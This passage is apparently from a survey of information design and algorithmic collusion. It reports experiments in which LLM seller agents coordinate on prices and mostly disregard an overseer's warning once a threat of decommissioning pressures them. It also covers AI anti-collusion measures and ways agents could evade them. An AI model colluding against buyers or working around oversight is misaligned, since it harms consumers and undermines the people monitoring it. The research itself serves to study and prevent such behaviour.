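Firms rarely managed to divide the markets by home territory without talking, even though the plan was obvious. Showing firms each rival's sales had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant here, but was significant in a version with four markets and no chat. In the groups that talked, collusion depended mainly on whether every member explicitly agreed to a plan. A proposal that everyone sees is common knowledge, but each firm may still doubt that the others will follow it, and the others' replies reduce that doubt.

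LLM sellers have benefited less clearly from a shared channel. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five GPT-4.1 sellers traded with five LLM buyers for 30 rounds. Each unit was worth 80 to sellers and 100 to buyers, so the researchers used 90 as the competitive price. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten, sellers couldn't communicate.

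With the channel, sellers asked for prices above 90, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Another LLM, which did not see their messages, also found more signs of coordination in their reasoning. But the average trade price was only 90.5, compared with 87.7 without the channel, and total profit was lower, at 451 compared with 613. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures, so the sessions don't show that the channel raised or lowered sellers' profit.

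One likely reason is that these buyers could refuse high prices and wait, even if talking helped sellers agree on them. The simulated buyers in Fonseca and Normann's experiment bought at any price up to 100, so sellers only had to agree among themselves.

Other information in the prompt had larger effects on prices. Agrawal and colleagues kept the channel open and warned sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licences for colluding. The average trade price fell to 86.2. When the researchers instead added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with low margins, the price rose to 96.3. With both messages it was 96.2, so the oversight warning had almost no effect on agents under pressure to raise profits.

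*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which 13 models had an optional chat channel. An LLM judge found serious signs of price-fixing in 19 to 75 percent of games, depending on the model. No version of the auctions removed chat entirely, so these figures don't measure its effect. When sellers couldn't message each other, some arranged prices with a buyer instead.

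### Identical prompts and copies of one model

A designer often gives every agent the same prompt and runs them all on the same model. The agents then have the same information, but not necessarily common knowledge, because an agent that reads "this week is unchecked" doesn't know that the others have read it too. Adding "every agent has received this exact message" brings them much closer to common knowledge, as long as they believe it.

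Copies of a model might also coordinate without such a message. If an agent knows that the other is a copy with the same prompt, it can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the copy will do. The strength of that evidence depends on how consistently the model answers. If copies withhold in half of all runs, independently of each other, an agent can be only 50 percent sure that its partner will withhold. In the checking example, the agent would then work, even though it knows its partner is a copy.

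In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied model copies that couldn't communicate. Ten agents each guessed a number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the size of the group or see each other's guesses. If all ten always make the same guess, the total is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 304, they need to respond to the same feedback in different ways.

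Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the game's instructions, the second also gave each agent its own persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To measure alignment, Riedl tested how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses had almost no predictive power with the first two prompts, but clearly had some with the third. Agents also developed more distinct roles with the third prompt.

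Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Groups did better when they combined alignment with different roles, but neither was enough alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this as evidence that coordination requires both. Thinking about others also caused problems for some agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, which got stuck reasoning endlessly when they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

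Giving these agents identical prompts therefore didn't align them, but telling them to consider the others did. The third prompt gave agents no new facts about what the others knew, however, and Riedl used only one task, in which everyone wanted the same outcome. The experiment can't show whether the same instruction would help sellers find a collusive price.

Agrawal and colleagues' auctions provide limited evidence on whether copies of a model collude better than different models. Trade prices averaged 91.4 among GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.6 among Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and 89.4 in mixed groups. The mixed groups earned the highest average profit, though the confidence intervals overlap. Copies showed no sign of colluding better, but the sellers could talk, which may have made similarity less important. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents also reached high prices without knowing their rival was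 a program, so agents don't need to know they are copies to keep prices high.

None of these experiments varied what LLM agents knew about each other's information. Researchers could run a simple test using the checking example, telling each agent that the week is unchecked and that the other agent has a 50 or 90 percent chance of having received the same message. Agents that reason as the theory assumes would never withhold at 50 percent, but might at 90. Repeating the test with and without telling the agents that they are copies would show whether that knowledge can replace a public announcement.

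## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and how precisely

A designer can also work backwards, by deciding how the agents should behave and then looking for information that makes them want to behave that way. In the procedure Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe in *Information Design*, the designer takes the game as fixed and commits to a rule that recommends an action to each agent based on the market state. The rule works if following its recommendation is each agent's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals about the state and the other agents' actions.

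Recommendations are enough because any other message would also lead an agent to some action, which the designer could recommend directly. A rule that agents want to obey is called a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) introduced the concept. The obedience conditions are linear in the rule's probabilities, so a designer who knows the payoffs can find the best rule with standard linear programming.

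### Two agents and two routes

Suppose two delivery agents each choose a route. The side route always pays 1.6. In good conditions, the main route pays 3 to an agent that has it to itself, or 1 each if both take it. In bad conditions, it pays nothing. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the agents can't tell which they face.

If the designer says nothing, the main route pays at most 1.5 on average, so both agents take the side route and earn 3.2 in total. A public announcement of the conditions doesn't help if both agents follow the same strategy. In good conditions, each takes the main route 70 percent of the time. The main route then pays 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, the same as the side route, so the total is still 3.2.

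The designer can do better with private recommendations. In good conditions, it picks one agent at random and tells it "main", and tells the other "side". In bad conditions, it tells both "side". The agents then earn 4.6 in good conditions and 3.2 in bad ones, an average of 3.9. Both obedience conditions hold:

- An agent told "main" knows that conditions are good and the other agent is on the side route. It earns 3 by obeying and 1.6 by disobeying.
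- An agent told "side" gets this message in half of the good cases and all of the bad ones, so the chance of good conditions is one-third. If they are good, the other agent is already on the main route. Disobeying would therefore earn 1 a third of the time, or 0.33 on average, compared with 1.6 for obeying.

Publicly informed agents could also reach 3.9 if they had some way to take turns. The agent on the side route would have no incentive to join the other, since sharing yields only 1. The agents only need to know whose turn it is, which the recommendations indicate.

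### Why more information can hurt

An agent alone on the roads would earn 1.6 without information and 2.3 on average if it knew the conditions. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that more information never harms a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. As Bergemann and Morris explain, his theorem also shows that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second.

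With several agents, an agent can no longer safely ignore information, because the others may act on it. Suppose sharing the main route in good conditions gives each agent 2 instead of 1. If the designer announces the conditions, both agents take the main route whenever it is good, because 2 is more than 1.6. Taking turns no longer works, because the agent due to use the side route would take the main route instead.

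| What the agents learn | Total if sharing pays 1 | Total if sharing pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The conditions, publicly | 3.2, or 3.9 with turns | 3.6 |
| The best public recommendation | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Private recommendations | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Private recommendations still work because an agent told "side" doesn't know whether conditions are good. If it disobeyed, it would earn 2 a third of the time, or 0.67 on average. If the designer publicly named the agent that should take the main route, the other would infer that conditions were good and take the main route too. The designer could prevent this by also naming an agent in a quarter of the bad cases, but that agent would earn nothing, which lowers the total to 3.7.

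Bergemann and Morris generalize from examples like this that private messages tend to work better when agents get in each other's way, as on the main route, and public ones when each agent gains from others doing the same. Information lets agents adapt to conditions, but it also makes it harder to get them to obey, because each agent must want to obey given everything it knows.

A designer therefore has less influence over agents that are already well informed. If each agent in the second version of the example had its own forecast of the conditions, the private recommendations would fail once those forecasts were right more than 89 percent of the time, because an agent told "side" would take the main route if it forecast good conditions.

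The designer may also be unsure of the payoffs. *Robust Optimization Approach to Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games* (Sezer and Eksin, 2023) studies this problem. In the route example, the designer doesn't need to know the payoffs exactly. Even when the payoff from sharing is 2, agents want to obey the recommendations as long as the side route's payoff is between 0.67 and 3.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

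The standard procedure assumes that if a game has several equilibria, the agents will play the one the designer prefers. With private recommendations on the two routes, this assumption is harmless because obedience is the only equilibrium. An agent told "side" could earn at most 1 on average by taking the main route, so it obeys regardless of what it expects the other agent to do. An agent told "main" can therefore expect to have the main route to itself, so it obeys too.

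In other cases, assuming that agents will choose the better equilibrium makes the danger of disclosure easy to miss. When the designer told two agents that their work would go unchecked, working and withholding effort were both equilibria. A designer who expected them to work would see no reason not to tell them.

In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva also consider a designer who expects the worst equilibrium. An example adapted from Bergemann and Morris shows how much this expectation can change the best policy. Two agents must each decide whether to adopt a new tool. Each gains 0.5 if both adopt it, but an agent that adopts alone loses 1. In 10 percent of cases, agent A needs the tool for its own work and gains 0.5 from adopting it even if B doesn't. Only A knows when it needs the tool.

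If the designer could choose the equilibrium, it could stay silent, because both agents always adopting the tool is an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium under silence, B never adopts it. The designer can guarantee more by sending messages:

- Announcing when A needs the tool guarantees joint adoption in 10 percent of cases.
- A public message that says "adopt" in all of those cases and some others can guarantee it in almost 15 percent.
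- A chain of private messages can guarantee it in almost 20 percent.

The designer starts the chain by sending B a message whenever A needs the tool and in slightly fewer than half as many other cases. B is then just over two-thirds sure that A will adopt, which is enough to make adopting worthwhile. In those other cases, A gets a message that makes it just over two-thirds sure that B will adopt, and so on. Each step adds almost half as many cases as the last, so the total approaches 20 percent. In the e-mail game, similar reasoning kept agents from acting together, but here it leads them to take the action the designer wants.

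The guarantees are "almost" 15 and 20 percent because at exactly those levels an agent would be indifferent and might not adopt. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) likewise notes that a designer who expects the worst equilibrium typically can't reach the best possible value exactly.

Simpler public messages can also be enough. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) finds that the best public policy for this kind of designer leads all agents to take the same action, which removes their doubts about what the others will do. In *Informational Puts* (2024), the designer releases information over time and can plan what to reveal if agents deviate from the intended path. In that setting, private information often does no better than public information.

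When patient sellers interact repeatedly, full collusion is an equilibrium under many disclosure rules, so a designer can't choose between those rules by comparing their worst equilibria. It is more useful to work out how patient sellers would have to be under each rule, and how confident that the others will collude, and then to test which outcomes the agents reach.

### When the intermediary works for the sellers

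The route payoffs could also describe two sellers deciding whether to enter a large market without knowing whether demand is strong. Suppose each seller earns 2 from sharing a strong market, and buyers there gain 4 if both sellers enter but 1 if only one does. Compared with full disclosure, private recommendations keep one seller out when demand is strong, which raises the sellers' average total from 3.6 to 3.9 and lowers the buyers' average gain by 1.5.

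The seller that stays out does so because the recommendation it receives leads it to think demand is probably weak. Neither seller has agreed to anything or fears a price war, so a designer who looked only for threats and punishments would miss this way of restricting competition.

Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents*, calculate what a mediator could achieve in a market where two firms with private costs choose quantities and demand is uncertain. Depending on its information policy, the mediator can maximise the firms' profits, the buyers' gain or total welfare. In each case, it can use a coarse policy that groups levels of demand and recommends the same quantities for each level in a group. The mediator must also ask the firms for their costs, so its policy has to discourage a firm from lying and then ignoring the recommendation.

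Information alone doesn't always let a mediator reduce output. Bergemann and Morris describe a market with many small firms that choose quantities, where a mediator trying to raise industry profit can't lower average output. It can only change how output varies with demand and between firms. Likewise, if both sellers in the original two-seller market know the demand, no recommendation can make it worthwhile for each to sell 3 in a single round, because a seller's best reply to 3 is to sell 4.5.

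In repeated markets, sellers may obey the intermediary because they would lose future profits if they didn't. The intermediary can then reduce the temptation to cheat by choosing what sellers learn. For example, it can hide booms, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, or keep the planned winning bid secret, as in the ring Kawai and colleagues studied.

A shared intermediary can also be useful. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, study an intermediary that can adapt prices to changing demand better than the sellers can. *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025) argues that some recently proposed remedies for companies like RealPage do not account for this benefit and may not prevent the harm.

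### Comparing the practical options

Most designers are likely to publish totals, delay or round the figures, inform only some agents, or let a mediator use the data, rather than calculate an optimal rule. Each option relies on a particular mechanism and can backfire when the market works differently.

| Option | How it can prevent collusion | When it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating | Sellers can't tell who cheated | Sellers have divided up markets, and totals hide the best places to cheat |
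| Delaying | A cheat profits for longer before rivals respond | Patient sellers wait, while buyers and honest agents use old data |
| Rounding | Small amounts of cheating go unnoticed | A rounding boundary marks the cartel's target |
| Informing only some agents | An agent can't deter cheating it can't see | The uninformed seller stops undercutting, as Coles did |
| Using a mediator | Each agent learns only what it needs to act | The mediator works for the sellers, or agents compare messages |

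Disclosing only total sales hides nothing when there are two sellers, because each can subtract its own sales to find the other's. With three or more, sellers can't tell from the total who cheated, but they may still be able to tell that someone did. That is enough for grim trigger, which punishes everyone. Aggregation is more effective at preventing punishment that targets only the cheat.

The effect of rounding depends on where the rounding boundaries are. Suppose demand in the two-seller market varies randomly, so each seller learns about the other's sales only from the platform's reports. With exact reports, patient sellers can hold each other to 3 units. If the platform rounds sales to the nearest unit, each can sell almost 3.5 units and still be reported as selling 3, and the average price falls from 6 to about 5. But the sellers could earn just as much by each selling almost 2.5 units,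 reported as 2, which would raise the price to about 7. This requires more patience, with a discount factor of at least 0.77.

A less detailed report can be much better or much worse for buyers. If it shows only whether a seller sold more than 3 units, the sellers can still sustain the full cartel. If the cutoff is 4, neither can detect cheating up to that level, so both sell 4. A designer should therefore avoid placing a cutoff near the cartel's target.

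Informing only some agents also does not guarantee that they will gain more than the others. In the bargaining experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, the only agent that knew the exact values could still earn less than its uninformed counterpart if it moved second. A neutral mediator with exact values did well in their trading tests, but a designer can rely on that result only if they control the mediator's goal.

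### Regulating the information that algorithms generate

Regulators could go beyond restricting what a platform publishes and try to stop algorithms from exchanging useful information through their own choices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a blanket ban on such exchanges would be counterproductive. They point to recent American laws and proposals that restrict communication between pricing algorithms or require them to act independently.

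To show what such a ban would require, they define an information-value-free equilibrium. In it, each agent wants to follow its part of the pattern, but could earn just as much by always taking one fixed action while the others carried on as before. The pattern therefore gives the agent no valuable information about what the others will do. Every Nash outcome has this property.

Taking turns on the main route does not pass the test. Suppose conditions are always good and sharing yields 1. Two agents that take turns get 2.3 each on average. An agent that always took the main route while the other kept to the schedule would get only 2, so knowing whose turn it is has a value of 0.3. If one agent kept the main route permanently, that would be a Nash outcome and pass the test. A ban on all valuable information would therefore allow this unequal arrangement but not the fair one.

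Hartline and colleagues prove that a computer with the full table of payoffs can quickly find an information-value-free equilibrium, but that a broad class of learning algorithms can't reliably reach one. These algorithms have no swap regret, meaning that in the long run they couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. For any such algorithm and any opponent that adjusts gradually, there are games in which play stays far from every information-value-free equilibrium.

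A simplified version of their proof shows why. Over 100 rounds, a learner chooses between three actions, and the payoffs change halfway through.

| Action | Payoff in rounds 1–50 | Payoff in rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

To avoid regret, the learner must choose action 1 for the first 50 rounds, earning 25. It can continue with action 1 for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that, replacing every choice of action 1 with action 3 would have earned more. It must choose action 2 in the remaining rounds, since action 3 earns less. It therefore earns at least 25 in total, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0. Learning alone has made its choices reflect valuable information about its surroundings.

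Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case games may not represent typical markets. Their result concerns information that arises while algorithms learn, so it doesn't justify letting a vendor pool competitors' confidential data. They recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors, common price recommendations and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They also suggest using data from actual use to test how algorithms behave, and giving legal protection to those that pass.

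### Adapting measures against human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes AI versions of five kinds of measures that authorities use against human cartels.

| Human measure | Version for AI agents | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, or loss of tools or market access | A developer can relaunch a slightly changed agent |
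| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to break away and hand over its logs | Agents may file false reports or take turns collecting rewards |
| Monitoring and auditing | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with random audits | Similar training can make honest agents act alike |
| Market design | Sealed choices, limited messages and delayed totals | The same limits can obstruct useful cooperation |
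| Governance | Independent oversight, gradual deployment and a human-operated shutdown | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

Idowu and colleagues also describe a leniency rule from 2023 that protects an agent from retaliation. In the two-seller market, a seller who cheats on the cartel earns 20.25 once and then 16 a round. If the platform topped up that 16 to 18 for as long as the rival retaliated, cheating would be more profitable than colluding at any discount factor. In theory, neither seller could then rely on the cartel, so it would never form and the platform would never have to pay. But a retaliating seller sells 4 units, the same as a competitive seller, so the platform would need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

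One proposal is to give agents different views of the market, delay or aggregate their feedback, and change their pseudonyms. All three measures could make it harder for agents to monitor each other. But the proposal draws on existing research without testing the measures together, and both aggregated feedback and unequal information can backfire. Changing pseudonyms wouldn't help when there are only two sellers, and it could let an agent escape its record of past offences.

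*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) leaves agents' information unchanged and discourages them from using it to retaliate. It cites earlier work in which imperfect monitoring of competitors only modestly reduced collusion among algorithms. The paper's method reduces a Q-learner's reward according to how differently it acts after its rival cheats and after its rival cooperates. A seller who always sells 3 units after cooperation and 4 after cheating gets the maximum penalty, while one who sells 4 in both cases gets none. The method also steers the algorithm's learning towards the competitive outcome.

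The method substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets, both where sellers chose prices and where they chose quantities. But a designer can use it only by controlling how the agents learn, which a platform hosting other firms' agents usually can't do. It also targets collusion that depends on punishment, whereas many of the Q-learners trained by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept prices high even though cheating would have been profitable.
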